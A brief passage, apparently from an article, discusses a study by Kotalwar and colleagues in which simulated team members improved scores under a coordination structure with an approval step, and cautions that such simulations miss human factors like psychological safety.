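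The scores changed although the researchers did nothing to make the simulated members friendlier or more trusting, so a coordination structure can improve a team's results without any change in warmth. But simulated members do not stay quiet for fear of embarrassment or resent an agent that rejects their work. With people, an approval step might depend on psychological safety, since a junior colleague has to feel able to refuse a senior one's figures. Kotalwar and colleagues present their results as a source of ideas for studies with real people, not a replacement for such studies.
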